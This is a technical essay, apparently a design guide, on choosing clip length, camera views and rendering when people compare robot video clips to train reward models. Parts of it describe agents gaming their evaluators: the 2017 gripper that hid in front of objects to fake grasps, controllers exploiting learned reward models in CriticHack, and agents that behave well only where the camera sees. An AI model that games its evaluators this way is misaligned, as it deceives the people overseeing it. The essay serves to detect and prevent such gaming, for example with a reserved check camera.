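Better evidence about people comes from research on video compression, where viewers compare clips to judge picture quality. In *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed 24 students pairs of clips lasting between 1.5 and 10 seconds. The students' accuracy rose linearly with clip length up to 7 seconds. It was significantly worse with 1.5-second clips than with clips of 5, 7 or 10 seconds.

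The researchers recommended 5-second clips because shorter clips leave time for more answers. Showing two 10-second clips one after the other, with 5 seconds to vote, takes 25 seconds. With 5-second clips, it takes 15 seconds, or 40% less time.

These results suggest that 1.5 seconds may be too short for viewers to notice fine differences that last throughout a clip, such as a slight tremor in a robot arm. They are less informative about brief events. Compression damages the whole video, so a longer look gives the viewer more evidence of the same flaw, whereas a dropped cup is obvious as soon as it falls.

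Mercer Moss and colleagues also describe earlier research on the effects of clip length. People tend to look at the same places just after a scene begins, but after 2 to 3 seconds their gazes differ much more. Two labelers watching a long clip may therefore see different events. In another experiment, viewers rated clips of one to four minutes higher than clips of 10 to 30 seconds, perhaps because they had become absorbed in the content and were less critical.

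Memory is a particular problem when clips play one after the other, because the labeler has to remember the first while watching the second. Playing them side by side avoids this, but then the labeler has to divide attention between them.

People may also give more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning. Vestergaard and Schultz (2015), in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, showed people two sequences of coins, one after the other, and asked which they wanted to keep. The coins appeared at about three per second, and no sequence lasted more than 7 seconds. When the two sequences had the same duration, participants preferred one with increasingly large coins 78% of the time.

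In a larger group, one sequence contained all the coins of the other plus some extra ones, so it was always worth more. Participants still chose the less valuable sequence 29% of the time when its coins grew and those of the better one shrank, but only 13% of the time when the pattern was reversed.

A leaky memory model, in which each coin counts for less as time passes, best explained these choices. Eight participants showed no leak. For the others, the time constant averaged 12.2 seconds, so an event t seconds before the end has a weight of exp(−t/12.2). If labelers judge robots in the same way, an event at the start of a 1.5-second clip counts 88% as much as one at the end, and an event at the start of an 8-second clip counts 52% as much.

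Other tasks show weaker effects. Viewers who rated the quality of 30-second clips gave the last ten seconds only 10% more weight than the first ten, according to research that Mercer Moss and colleagues cite. If these viewers had the average leak from the coin experiment, they would have given the last ten seconds about five times as much weight as the first ten.

Researchers have also proposed that people judge an experience by its most extreme moment and its end, which is called the peak-and-end rule. *From Experience to Memory* describes the first explicit test, from 1993, in which people moved a slider to show how they felt while watching short, plotless film clips. Their most extreme rating and their final one together best predicted how they later rated the whole clip.

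The rule seems to hold less well for milder experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study in which people rated ordinary days. Their average feeling predicted the rating best, and the end hardly mattered. People also differ. In *Preference-based serial decisions are counterintuitively influenced by emotion regulation and conscientiousness*, most participants preferred sequences that ended well, but 17 preferred the reverse.

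None of these experiments involved robots, so it is uncertain how much extra weight labelers give to the end of a clip. The harm depends on where the software cuts the clips. If it cuts at random, the same kind of fault comes early in some clips and late in others, so the effect should partly average out. If every clip shows a whole attempt, the reach always comes first and the placement last, so labelers who give more weight to endings would consistently treat a careless reach as less serious than it is.

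### Longer clips rarely help with rare faults

Short clips often miss rare faults, which is a reason to consider longer ones. Suppose an arm briefly knocks against the shelf once a minute. A random 1.5-second clip contains a knock with probability 1.5/60, or 2.5%. A pair of clips is most useful for learning about knocks when exactly one clip contains one. This happens with probability 2 × 0.025 × 0.975, or 4.9%, which is about 34 of 700 pairs.

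With 8-second clips, the probability of a knock is 13.3% per clip, and the probability that exactly one clip in a pair contains a knock is 23.1%. But if each answer takes five times as long, as in the table above, labelers can compare only 140 pairs in the same time. About 32 of those pairs have a knock on exactly one side, so the longer clips bring no gain. Labelers see about the same amount of behavior either way, and so about the same number of knocks. The longer clips also contain more of other behavior, which makes it harder to tell that the knock decided the answer.

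Longer clips help more if the fault takes time to unfold. If a labeler has to see a full second of the arm's movement to recognize the fault, a random 1.5-second clip contains that whole second with probability 0.5/60, and an 8-second clip with probability 7/60. About 12 of the 700 short pairs would then show the complete fault in exactly one clip, compared with about 29 of the 140 long pairs.

Cutting clips around logged events is much more effective. If a force sensor records every knock, the software can make 70 of the 700 pairs by matching a clip that contains a knock with one that doesn't. The other 630 pairs, chosen at random, include about 31 more such pairs, for a total of 101 instead of 34. Collecting 70 knocks takes about 70 minutes of robot time but no extra labeling time. Showing knocks more often than they happen doesn't in principle distort the reward, because the reward model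 scores each step and the agent is still penalized only for the knocks it causes.

The knock should come at a different point in each clip, because people give extra weight to whatever comes at the end. The random pairs are still necessary, because a log contains only the kinds of fault that someone thought to record.

When no sensor can detect the event, a model may be able to find it. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), people had to compare answers to questions about very long videos, so a model picked out the key moments for them to watch. This saves a lot of viewing time, but people can't consider any moment the model misses.

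### Setting the length with a pilot

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the length as challenging to choose, and suggests that labelers could adjust it or that the agent could adapt it during training. Either way, both clips in a pair should have the same length, because the standard formula for predicting people's choices adds up the reward over all steps. If equally good behavior earns 0.5 per second, a 4-second clip has a total reward of 2 and a 2-second clip a total of 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose the longer one 73% of the time.

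A small pilot is enough to choose a starting length:

1. Measure how long the important events last, including enough of the lead-up to understand them. If a cup placement takes 3 seconds, 1.5-second clips can't show it.
2. Pick about 40 pairs of moments and cut each pair at several lengths, such as 1.5, 4 and 8 seconds. Give different lengths of the same pair to different labelers, with five answers for each version.
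3. Record how long each answer takes and how often people click "tie" or "can't tell".
4. Show the labelers both attempts in full, with replays and any useful measurements, and ask again. The share of first answers that agree with the second ones is the accuracy at that length.
5. Choose the length that gives reliable answers for the least labeling time.

Based on the judging times in the table, the first round takes just under two hours of labeling. It gives 200 answers per clip length, which is enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 90%.

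Suppose people in the pilot answer correctly 75% of the time for 1.5-second clips and 90% of the time for 4-second clips. To get the right majority at least 95% of the time, a designer needs nine independent answers about the short clips, which take 36 seconds in total, or three about the longer clips, which take 30 seconds. The longer clips therefore need slightly less labeling time, even though each answer takes two and a half times as long. If accuracy on the short clips had been 85%, five answers taking 20 seconds in total would have been enough, and the short clips would have been the better choice.

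Some signs of a wrong choice appear only once labeling is under way:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Many "can't tell" answers, or many ties between segments that the logs show to be different | Too short |
| Labelers replay clips or explain their choices by what probably happened next | Too short |
| The agent does well from moment to moment but doesn't finish the task | Too short |
| Labelers answer before the clips end | Too long |
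| Labelers' reasons mention only the last few seconds | Too long |
| The same fault costs a clip fewer votes when it comes early | Too long |

A low rate of "can't tell" answers doesn't prove that the clips are long enough. The 2017 instructions for the Atari games told labelers to keep such answers to a minimum unless they were truly confused. Labelers given such instructions may guess or click "tie" instead.

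The right length can also change during training. Early on, one robot may fall over within a second while the other stays up, and a short clip is enough to show this. Later, both may reach the shelf smoothly and differ only in how they let go of the cup. Repeating the pilot makes sense when ties become more common, since the clips may no longer show the part of the task where the attempts differ.

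## Choosing the camera view and the rendering

A clip of the right length can still hide what matters if the camera is in the wrong place. A camera flattens a three-dimensional scene, so everything along a line out from the lens lands on the same spot in the picture. A 5 cm cube 1 meter away looks as large as a 10 cm cube 2 meters away, so a labeler who doesn't know the cube's size can't tell which of the two is in the clip.

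Flattening also shortens any distance that runs toward or away from the camera, an effect known as foreshortening. If a gap of length g makes an angle θ with the line of sight, then

visible length = g × sin θ

Suppose a gripper has stopped 10 mm short of a cup, and the picture has 2 pixels per millimeter, so 1,000 pixels cover half a meter.

| Angle between the gap and the line of sight | Visible length | Pixels |
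|---|---|---|
| 90° (from the side) | 10 mm | 20 |
| 60° | 8.7 mm | 17 |
| 30° | 5.0 mm | 10 |
| 10° | 1.7 mm | 3 |
| 0° (along the gap) | 0 mm | 0 |

The camera doesn't have to be exactly to the side, since a view at 60° still shows 87% of the gap. But at 10°, only about 3 pixels separate a miss from a touch, and blur or video compression can easily erase them.

Solid objects need a view even closer to side-on, because near surfaces hide far ones (occlusion). Suppose the gripper and the cup face each other with flat surfaces 20 mm wide. From the side (90°), a labeler sees 10 mm of background between them. At 80° the strip of background shrinks to 6.4 mm, at 70° to 2.6 mm, and below about 63° it disappears. The labeler sees part of the cup's surface where the background was, and has to guess from the shading whether the gripper touches it.

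The robot itself often blocks the view. In *Visibility optimization in manipulation tasks for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm*, Holladay, Herlant and colleagues (2016) looked for arm movements that keep the target in the user's sight. They point out that handling objects inevitably hides some of them, so a planner has to balance visibility against completing the task.

Poor views are common. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 videos of real robots at work, filmed by up to three cameras, and labeled whether each view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. Most of these were partial, which is arguably worse for labeling than insufficient, because a person who sees part of what happened is less likely to click "can't tell".

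### The gripper that seemed to grasp

The simulated robot in the 2017 project fooled labelers by holding its gripper between the camera and the object, because the labelers had only one view and the gripper and object overlapped in it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected machine behavior, adds that the robot never learned the fine motor skills needed to handle objects.

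An agent that starts with random movements will usually find this trick before it finds a real grasp, because a real grasp needs the right position in three dimensions and a fake one needs it in only two. In a made-up example, if the gripper can move through 50 cm of depth and has to be within a 2 cm range to grasp, about 25 times as many positions look right on camera as allow a real grasp.

The gripper's size in the picture is a clue to its depth, because a gripper closer to the camera looks bigger. If the object is 1 meter from the camera and the gripper floats 10 cm in front of it, the gripper looks 11% larger than it would at the object. Labelers could use this clue only if they knew how large the gripper should look at the object.

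The team drew thick white lines into the scene to make depth easy to estimate. OpenAI reported that this addressed the problem, but gave no figures for how often labelers were right before and after.

The lines show how far away the gripper is, but not whether its fingers have closed on anything. A gripper at the right depth can still hide the object or hover a few millimeters from it. The lines also help only labelers who look at them and know what they mean. A simulator can draw them exactly, but on a real robot someone has to mark the table or measure the depth.

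*CriticHack* (2026) suggests that a fake grasp may do significant harm even if labelers prefer a real one when they see both. In its experiments, learned reward models scored camera images, and a robot's controller trained on the scores. Most failed attempts scored low, but attempts on the wrong object looked like progress and scored well above the other failures. Training turned low-scoring failures into successes but also into wrong-object attempts, even where successes scored higher. In one arrangement of a stacking task, the share of wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%.

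The same thing could happen with the gripper. Early in training there are few real grasps, so a fake one is mostly compared with clips in which the gripper misses altogether, and it wins. A designer can check for this before training starts. *CriticHack* correctly predicted which of three object placements training would exploit, using only attempts by the untrained controller. That case involved the wrong object, not a trick of perspective, and the judge was a model. The 2017 gripper remains the standard example with human labelers.

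Models that judge robot videos also make mistakes that look like problems with depth. *RoboReward* (2026) describes an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. The paper describes such errors as easy for people to catch, so replacing labelers with a model doesn't remove the need for a good view.

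### How the viewing angle changes people's answers

People's ability to notice a gap seems to closely follow how large the gap looks from the camera's position. In 2009, Reitsma and O'Sullivan studied how large a gap viewers tolerate when animated objects collide without quite touching. Once they allowed for foreshortening and occlusion, the tolerance stayed constant over a wide range of viewing angles, so a designer can measure the threshold from one angle and calculate it for others. If labelers can just notice a 3 mm gap from the side, they will need a gap of about 6 mm when the line of sight is 30° from the direction of the gap, and about 17 mm when it is 10° away.

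Viewers tolerated some errors more in a realistic game of snooker than in the abstract scenes of earlier experiments, though a realistic scene with more neutral content did not increase tolerance. A threshold measured with plain blocks may therefore be too low for a cluttered kitchen.

When the view is unclear, people may make one kind of error more often than another. Stüvel, Egges and van der Stappen, in *Perception of collisions between virtual characters* (2016), asked people whether two animated characters collided. Half of the 32 videos showed a collision. Participants were right 68% of the time, and 72% in a pilot with still images that varied how much of the gap between the characters was visible. They tended to answer "not colliding" and did worst when the bodies overlapped by 3 cm. If labelers have the same bias with robots, a majority vote will miss light contacts.

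A raised camera helps when viewers need to judge spacing on the ground. In *The influence of viewing perspective on decision-making and visual search behaviour*, 19 skilled youth footballers watched the same plays from a player's position and from above it. They made better decisions with the raised view, most likely because it showed them more of the relevant information. But a camera looking straight down foreshortens height, so a cup on a shelf and a cup 5 cm above the shelf look almost the same.

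Both clips in a pair should be filmed from the same angle. In *How much do you perceive this?* (2019), people watched crowds of virtual figures from three cameras and said in which video the figures stood farthest apart. Only 22% saw no difference, and the others split about evenly among the cameras. If one robot is filmed from above and the other from the side, a labeler may be responding to the camera angle rather than the robots' behavior.

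#### Cameras that move

When a camera follows a walking robot or is mounted on its wrist, everything in the picture moves, and the viewer has to work out how much of that movement belongs to the object. Duinkharjav, Kang and colleagues measured the errors people make in doing this in *Evaluating Visual Perception of Object Motion in Dynamic Environments*. Their 38 participants watched 2-second videos in which the ground slid toward them at an angle. A marker appeared halfway through, and participants said whether it was moving left or right across the ground. When the ground approached at 1 m/s from 15° off straight ahead, a marker moving right at 0.15 m/s appeared not to move sideways, and markers moving right more slowly seemed to move left.

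The researchers then tried to correct the error in two more realistic scenes, with 22 viewers each. In one, a golf ball traveled 20° to one side.

| Version of the golf scene | Direction people saw, on average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.1° to the wrong side | 29.1° |
| Camera raised and tilted down | 4.8° to the wrong side | 24.8° |
| Raised camera and scenery behind the ball | 5.5° to the correct side | 14.5° |

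Changing the camera angle alone removed about 4 degrees of the error, and adding scenery removed another 10. Background close to the moving object gives people something to judge its motion against. In the other scene, a hot-air balloon in an open sky, adding clouds had a similar effect.

Many people also misunderstood the question. The team excluded 36 of its 78 recruits because they seemed to report the marker's motion relative to themselves rather than to the ground, even after training with feedback. Labelers judging whether a robot walks straight could make the same mistake.

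A fixed camera avoids all this. If the robot walks too far for a fixed camera, the camera should at least move steadily. While animating a runner, Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin noticed that the motion looked jerky when the camera matched every acceleration of the runner's body, and more natural when the camera moved at constant speed. The observation was informal, but it suggests that a tracking camera can make a smooth robot look jerky.

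#### Behavior that suits one camera

The viewing angle can also shape the behavior. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa planned arm movements that show an observer early on which of two bottles the robot will grasp. If the plan doesn't account for viewpoint, the arm swings out to the right to signal the right-hand bottle. This is clear from above or from across the table, but hardly noticeable to someone sitting beside the robot. The researchers therefore projected each movement onto the observer's picture plane and optimized it there. For the observer at the side, the arm arcs upward, because the farther bottle appears higher in that picture. In large user studies, people understood such movements significantly better.

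The robot communicated well from the chosen viewpoint and less well from others. When an object blocked part of the view, the optimized motion was straight in the hidden stretch and more exaggerated where the observer could see it. The researchers intended this. An agent trained on comparisons from one camera has a similar incentive, for the reasons given earlier, and may become careful only where the camera can see.

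### Stick figures, solid bodies and real video

In a simulator, the designer also chooses how to draw the robot. *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models* (Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin, 1998) tested whether this choice affects what people notice. Students watched pairs of 4-second animations of a runner and said whether the two motions were the same or different. Each student judged 20 pairs drawn as stick figures and 20 drawn as solid bodies made of polygons. The motions differed in half of the pairs. The lighting, ground and camera were the same for both styles.

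Three groups of students judged three kinds of change. The researchers exaggerated the twist of the torso by up to 10 times, exaggerated the arm swing by up to 1.5 times, or added a wobble of up to 0.15 radians (about 9°) to the waist, shoulders and neck. They scored each student with

sensitivity = ½ × [ln(H / (1 − H)) − ln(F / (1 − F))]

where H is the share of different pairs that the student called different, and F is the share of identical pairs that the student called different. Guessing gives 0. The measure doesn't reward a student for simply saying "different" more often, since this raises F as well as H.

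| Change to the motion | Students | Average gain in sensitivity with the solid body | A student who scores 73% with stick figures would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso twist | 26 | 0.43 | 81% |
| Arm swing | 24 | 0.41 | 80% |
| Added wobble | 26 | 0.74 | 85% |

The last column converts the gains into accuracy for a student with no preference for either answer. All three gains were statistically significant. Several students were sure they had done better with the stick figures when they had done worse, so asking labelers which style they find clearer is an unreliable way to choose between them.

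Hodgins and colleagues warn that solid bodies may not be better for every kind of motion. They knew the animations well and answered nearly every question correctly in both styles, so practice may reduce the difference between the styles. Later work partly supports the original result. Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008), in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, found that people were more sensitive to some errors in jumping and falling motions when the character looked more human.

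Going from a solid body to real video seems to matter less. In *Can We Distinguish Biological Motions of Virtual Humans?*, Hoyet, Multon and colleagues (2010) showed 18 people pairs of clips of a man lifting dumbbells and asked which weight was heavier. Some pairs were real video, and in others a virtual character repeated the man's recorded movements. Accuracy was similar in both. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and with so few people, either format could still have a small advantage. Participants said the comparison was harder with the virtual character because they couldn't see its muscles tighten.

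A simplified drawing of a robot can leave out details that people use, such as a bending cable or a cup that shifts slightly in the grip. A sensible default is to draw the robot with its real shape, on a textured floor and with shadows, and to use the same style for both clips. If one clip showed a stick figure and the other a solid body, people could mistake a difference in the drawing for a difference in the motion.

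### Adding cameras

One camera can miss a gap completely. With two cameras at right angles, foreshortening alone can't hide a gap, because at least one camera shows 71% or more of the gap's length whichever way it points. A third camera at right angles to both raises this minimum only to 82%, so it mainly helps when something blocks the view.

Recent tests of extra cameras used models as judges. Liang and colleagues used their robot videos to test whether 27 automated evaluators could detect when the task advanced and when it was set back. Nearly all did worse when the video came from a camera with a poor view of the same events. Five of the models accept video from several cameras as separate inputs, and all five did better with a poor main view plus two other views than with a good view alone. A model that received the views tiled into one picture didn't benefit from the extra cameras.

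People comparing clips have a "can't tell" button, but none of the automated evaluators had a way to report that the images showed too little to judge. When the camera showed nothing of the task, most of the evaluators that compared two images at a time still reported progress.

Some systems average scores across cameras. *RMTL* (2026) takes the mean of six views because a model gave them very different scores at the same instant. In *AnyviewMeter* (2026), averaging two cameras only slightly improved a reward model's correlation with the reference ranking, from about 0.85 to 0.87. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can also hide a failure that is visible from only one camera. If five views appear to show a grasp and each gets a score of 0.9, while the sixth shows the gap and gets 0.1, the mean is still 0.77, whereas a person who sees the gap in one view will ignore the other five.

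That person has to be looking at the right view, though. Two clips with two views each make four moving pictures, and nobody can follow four in 1.5 seconds. The pictures also shrink if the two views share the space of one. At half scale, the side view of the 10 mm gap spans 10 pixels instead of 20. That is more than the 3 pixels of a full-size view at 10°, but moving the only camera to 30° would also have given 10 pixels, without adding a second view.

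Showing the views one after the other avoids most of this. The labeler watches both clips from the first camera, then watches them again from the second, and answers. At 4 seconds per answer, 700 comparisons take 47 minutes. If the replay adds 2.5 seconds to each, they take 76 minutes. Replaying only the quarter of the pairs in which the gripper comes near an object brings the total down to 54 minutes. The software should choose those pairs using the robot's recorded position rather than how the clips look, or it will skip cases where the first view is misleading.

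### Watching in person

Someone standing next to the robot sees it with two eyes and can lean over for a better look. Moving the head 30 cm sideways at a distance of 1 meter changes the viewing angle by about 17°. If the person starts 10° off the line of the gap, this can increase the gap's visible length from 1.7 mm to 4.5 mm.

There is some indirect evidence that a flat screen makes people less accurate. In the experiment with the yellow marker, an unbiased viewer would have seen no sideways motion when the marker approached at 15° to the line of sight. Duinkharjav and colleagues measured 6.2° on ordinary monitors, an error of 8.8°. Earlier studies of similar scenes in virtual reality, where each eye gets its own picture, found about 12°, an error of about 3°. The studies used different people and equipment, so the screen may not explain the whole difference.

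Watching in person has drawbacks for comparisons. The two attempts happen one after the other, the observer can't replay them, and the observer, like a camera, may have a bad view. In-person evaluations such as *RoboArena* therefore aren't necessarily accurate about small gaps or brief contacts. A designer can find out what the clips leave out by filming 50 pairs of attempts while people judge them on the spot, then showing the clips to other labelers. Pairs on which the two groups disagree are worth watching again from other angles.

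### Setting up the views

The designer can start from the list of properties and identify the distance or surface that reveals each one. The designer can then point the camera at a right angle to that distance, from the side where the robot won't block the view.

| Property | View that shows it | View that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper has closed on the cup | From the side, level with the fingers | From behind the gripper |
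| Cup stands on the shelf and not above it | From the side, level with the shelf | From above |
| Arm keeps its distance from other cups on the table | From above | Level with the table |
| Foot clears the floor | From the side, near floor level | From above |
| Robot walks in a straight line | From above, with a fixed camera | From the side |

If no single camera view shows all the important properties, the designer can ask about the grasp in one set of comparisons and about clearance in another, each with its own view. Zooming in puts more pixels on the gap but leaves out the rest of the scene.

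People sometimes disagree about which camera view is better, so the designer's judgment alone isn't enough to choose one. In *Which Viewpoint Shows it Best?* (2024), people compared pairs of views and picked the one that better showed an activity, and they agreed 78.5% of the time. It's better to test the views with about 20 attempts whose outcomes are known, each filmed from every candidate view. Some should be deliberate fakes, with the gripper in front of the object, beside it or just above it. The best view is the one from which labelers catch the most fakes.

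Depth cues are easy to add in a simulator. If a camera looks down at 30° and a gripper floats 10 cm in front of the object along the line of sight, the gripper covers the object in the picture. But with a light directly overhead, their shadows fall 8.7 cm apart on the table and appear 4.3 cm apart in the picture, or about 87 pixels. A grid on the table also helps, as does drawing the gripper half-transparent when it covers the object. On a real robot, a lamp can cast the shadows and tape can mark the grid.

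The reward model needs the same information as the labelers. If labelers judge from the side but the reward model receives only images from the front camera, it gets different labels for images that look alike and can't learn what separates them. Giving it the side camera's images, or the positions of the gripper and the object, solves this.

Finally, the designer should reserve one camera, at a right angle to the labelers' view if possible, and withhold its images from both the labelers and the reward model. After training, people judge 100 attempts from this camera and, separately, from the usual one. If 92 attempts look successful from the usual view but only 61 from the reserved one, the agent has probably learned to make failures look like successes from the usual view. If the reserved view is clear and people find no fake successes in 100 attempts, the true rate of fakes is probably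 below 3%.

The reserved camera works as a check only as long as it doesn't influence the training. A designer who trains ten agents and keeps the one that looks best from that camera is already using it for selection. Once the camera has exposed a fake, its view should be added to the labelers' clips, and the next check needs a camera in a new position.

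## Showing differences in speed, smoothness and timing

Even from the best camera position, labelers may be unable to tell which of two robots moves faster or more smoothly. People can detect fairly small differences between two steady speeds, but they are much worse at noticing that something is speeding up or slowing down. A very short pause may not appear in the video.

### Comparing two steady speeds

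Vision scientists usually study speed with patches of moving dots, which give the observer little to judge except the motion. The observer watches two patches, side by side or one after the other, and says which moved faster. After hundreds of trials with speed differences of various sizes, the experimenter fits a psychometric function and reads off the threshold. *Visual Acceleration Perception for Simple and Complex Motion Patterns* (Mueller and Timney, 2016) puts the threshold at 4 to 7% of the speed, based on earlier experiments. *Speed change discrimination for motion in depth using constant world and retinal speeds* (Lee, Ales and Harris, 2019) gives 5 to 7% for sideways motion at the speeds people judge best.

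Those figures come mostly from small numbers of highly practiced observers. Manning, Thomas and Braddick (2018), in *Can speed be judged independent of direction?*, tested 65 people who were new to such experiments, although each first did at least 176 practice trials. Two patches appeared side by side for 0.3 seconds. In the first experiment, with 12 people, the average Weber fraction (the speed difference, as a share of speed, that people judged correctly 84% of the time) was 20% when the patches moved in directions 45° apart and 28% when they moved in directions 90° apart. At the usual 75% rate, the fractions would be about 13% and 19%.

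Across the four experiments, people generally compared speeds more precisely when both patches moved in the same direction. When one patch moved upward, the Weber fraction was about 20% larger if the other moved in a different direction. People also tended to see diagonal motion as faster than horizontal or vertical motion. Danilova and colleagues found little effect of direction, but their five observers were highly trained. A simple precaution is to choose pairs in which both robots move across the picture in the same direction.

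When Danilova and colleagues moved the patches up to 10 degrees of visual angle apart, about 10 cm on a screen 60 cm away, observers compared speeds with almost the same precision. Playing clips side by side therefore shouldn't make speeds much harder to compare. The displays were too brief for observers to look from one patch to the other, and the patches lay 5 degrees from the point of gaze. In an experiment of this kind with 19 people, the speeds had to differ by 38 to 40% for observers to be right 79.4% of the time.

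In *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match*, de'Sperati and Baud Bovy (2017) showed students ten minutes of real video of a match. For 100 of them, the video ran 4% or 12% too fast or too slow. Nobody mentioned the speed when asked whether anything in the video was strange, even when the question referred to motion. The students then had to choose between "too slow" and "too fast", and the researchers estimated a threshold of about 18% from their answers. Because each person gave only one answer, the threshold could lie anywhere from 10% to 73%. In a second experiment, 100 students judged short segments of the match, knowing that they were judging speed, and the threshold fell to 9%.

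If accuracy follows the usual S-shaped curve, these thresholds predict how often people would be right about a difference of 4%:

| Viewers and task | Difference needed | Expected accuracy at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced observers in good conditions | 4–7% | 65–75% |
| Students judging the speed of soccer clips | 9% | 62% |
| Manning and colleagues' first experiment | 20–28% (for 84% correct) | 56–58% |
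| Danilova and colleagues' 19 participants | 38–40% (for 79.4% correct) | 54% |

The first row is probably a best case for most robot clips, because labelers also have to watch the gripper, the cup and the outcome. The shoulder, elbow and hand of a robot arm also move at different speeds, so two labelers may compare different parts.

Laboratory thresholds can also underestimate people's ability. Brief patches of dots lack cues found in real clips, such as the edge of a table that the robot passes, and labelers can watch a clip for longer or replay it. The soccer viewers had a lower threshold than most of the newcomers who watched dots, even though they had no second clip for comparison and relied on their sense of how fast a match should look. de'Sperati and Baud Bovy suggest that people may do better with close-ups of human movement and worse with flowing water, but they didn't test this.

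A robot arm has no familiar natural speed, and people misjudge the speed of even everyday scenes. Rossi, Montanaro and de'Sperati (2018), in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, found that people usually underestimated the speed, by 2% on average when the camera was moving and by 32% when the clip showed only physical motion. When people compare two clips of the same kind of scene, these errors mostly cancel.

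### Noticing changes in speed

Mueller and Timney cite an experiment in which the starting and final speeds had to differ by at least 25% before people noticed any acceleration, and other studies found much larger thresholds. In their own experiment, seven practiced observers watched two displays of dots for 0.75 seconds each, one after the other. One display moved at a constant speed, and the other sped up or slowed down but had the same average speed. To detect the change, observers needed it to be 38 to 41% of the average speed for dots moving sideways, and 26 to 30% for dots streaming toward or away from the center of the screen. Observers detected slowing down about as well as speeding up.

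A robot arm that slows from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s during a clip changes its speed by about 20%, and many labelers would see its motion as steady. If a second arm speeds up evenly from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s over a 0.75-second clip while a third moves at a constant 1.0 m/s, both cover 75 cm. The accelerating arm is 3.75 cm behind halfway through the clip but catches up by the end, so the final frame does not show the difference.

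When a robot walks toward the camera at a steady speed, its image grows faster as it gets closer. Between 3 meters and 1.5 meters away, the image doubles in size and its rate of growth quadruples. Lee and colleagues tested whether people take this into account. Nine observers tried to detect a sudden change of speed in lines that approached either at a constant real speed or at a constant speed on the retina, and they did about equally badly in both cases. A side view is therefore safer if labelers have to judge whether a robot walks at an even pace.

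#### Wavering and trembling

A robot looks unsteady when its speed repeatedly rises and falls, and how easily people notice depends on how often it does so. In *Sensitivity to Acceleration in the Human Early Visual System*, Nakayama and Motoyoshi (2017) showed four observers two striped patterns for 2 seconds. The speed of one pattern rose and fell at a rate between 0.25 and 8 times per second. When observers could follow the stripes over a long distance, they were equally sensitive to all rates up to 2 per second and less sensitive to faster ones. When they could see the stripes only through a short window, they were most sensitive at about 1 per second and missed slower changes more often.

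Slow changes also became harder to detect when the observers had to identify numbers in the middle of the screen. The researchers concluded that people notice slow changes by tracking the object attentively but notice faster ones without much attention. Mueller and Timney instead think people detect acceleration poorly because they lack brain cells that respond to it directly. Under either explanation, labelers should see an arm that wavers once or twice a second more easily than one that trembles eight times a second. They may overlook a gradual loss of speed if they are watching the cup.

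### Errors that viewers accept in animation

Animators have tested how far they can alter a recorded movement before it looks wrong. Their experiments show whole bodies performing familiar actions, so they resemble robot clips more than experiments with moving dots do. But in most of them, people judge one animation at a time. A labeler comparing two clips would probably notice smaller differences.

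In Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues' *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, a virtual character threw a tennis ball. The researchers changed the speed of the ball as it left the hand but kept the thrower's movement the same. Fifteen people said whether each throw looked correct. Fifteen others judged balls that rolled off a ramp and then flew along the same paths. The table gives the change in speed that people accepted half the time:

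| Change to the ball's speed | Thrown by a person | Released from a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, overarm path | 48% | 25% |
| Slower, overarm path | 26% | 35% |
| Faster, underarm path | 48% | 14% |
| Slower, underarm path | 14% | 39% |

People tolerated a ball that flew too fast when it came from a hand and too slowly when it came from a ramp. When Vicovaro and colleagues sped up or slowed down the thrower's arm to match the ball, people didn't accept significantly larger changes. Nobody knows whether labelers judge a robot arm more like a person or more like a ramp, so a designer can't predict which error they would miss. The ball's speed always matches the arm's movement on a real robot, but it may not in a simulator with faulty physics, and an agent could learn to exploit the fault without labelers objecting.

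Researchers have also altered the moment of release in a throw. In *FauxThrow* (2022), the effect of this timing error depended on the combination of camera view, throwing distance and arm movement, so a threshold measured from one camera view may not hold for another.

In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to recorded human jumps. People detected errors in horizontal speed more easily than in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. A later experiment by Reitsma and colleagues suggests that viewers may also need to see the preparation for a jump, which a randomly cut clip can leave out.

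Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne measured how well people notice a moving limb changing length in *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*. Robot limbs don't normally stretch, but the experiments show how much a threshold depends on what viewers expect and what else they are doing. Viewers watched a simple two-part arm whose hand moved in a circle. When the change always happened at the same point in the movement, they noticed a lengthening of 2.7%, about as small a difference as people can see between two still lines. The threshold was 5.6% in a second group, who could not predict the change, and 10.5% when people also had to count how often the hand reversed direction.

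Gradual changes could be even larger and still go unnoticed. When the arm shrank over 4 seconds while people counted reversals, it had to change by 19.7% for them to notice, compared with 6.9% when it grew. A labeler watching whether the hand reaches the cup is similarly occupied, and could miss a change in the rest of the arm that would be obvious to someone looking for it.

### How people judged robots' movements

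Engineers often describe smoothness in terms of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If r(t) is the position of a robot's hand and a movement lasts T seconds, they can add up the squared jerk:

S = ∫ (d³r/dt³)² dt, from 0 to T

A lower S means a smoother movement. A "minimum jerk" movement has the lowest possible S for its distance and duration, and people's reaching movements are often close to it. In Calvert, Tran and colleagues' *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022), a robot arm handed objects to 32 people using four models of human reaching. One model produced a straight minimum-jerk movement, two combined separate minimum-jerk movements into a curve, and one used part of an ellipse fitted to recordings of people.

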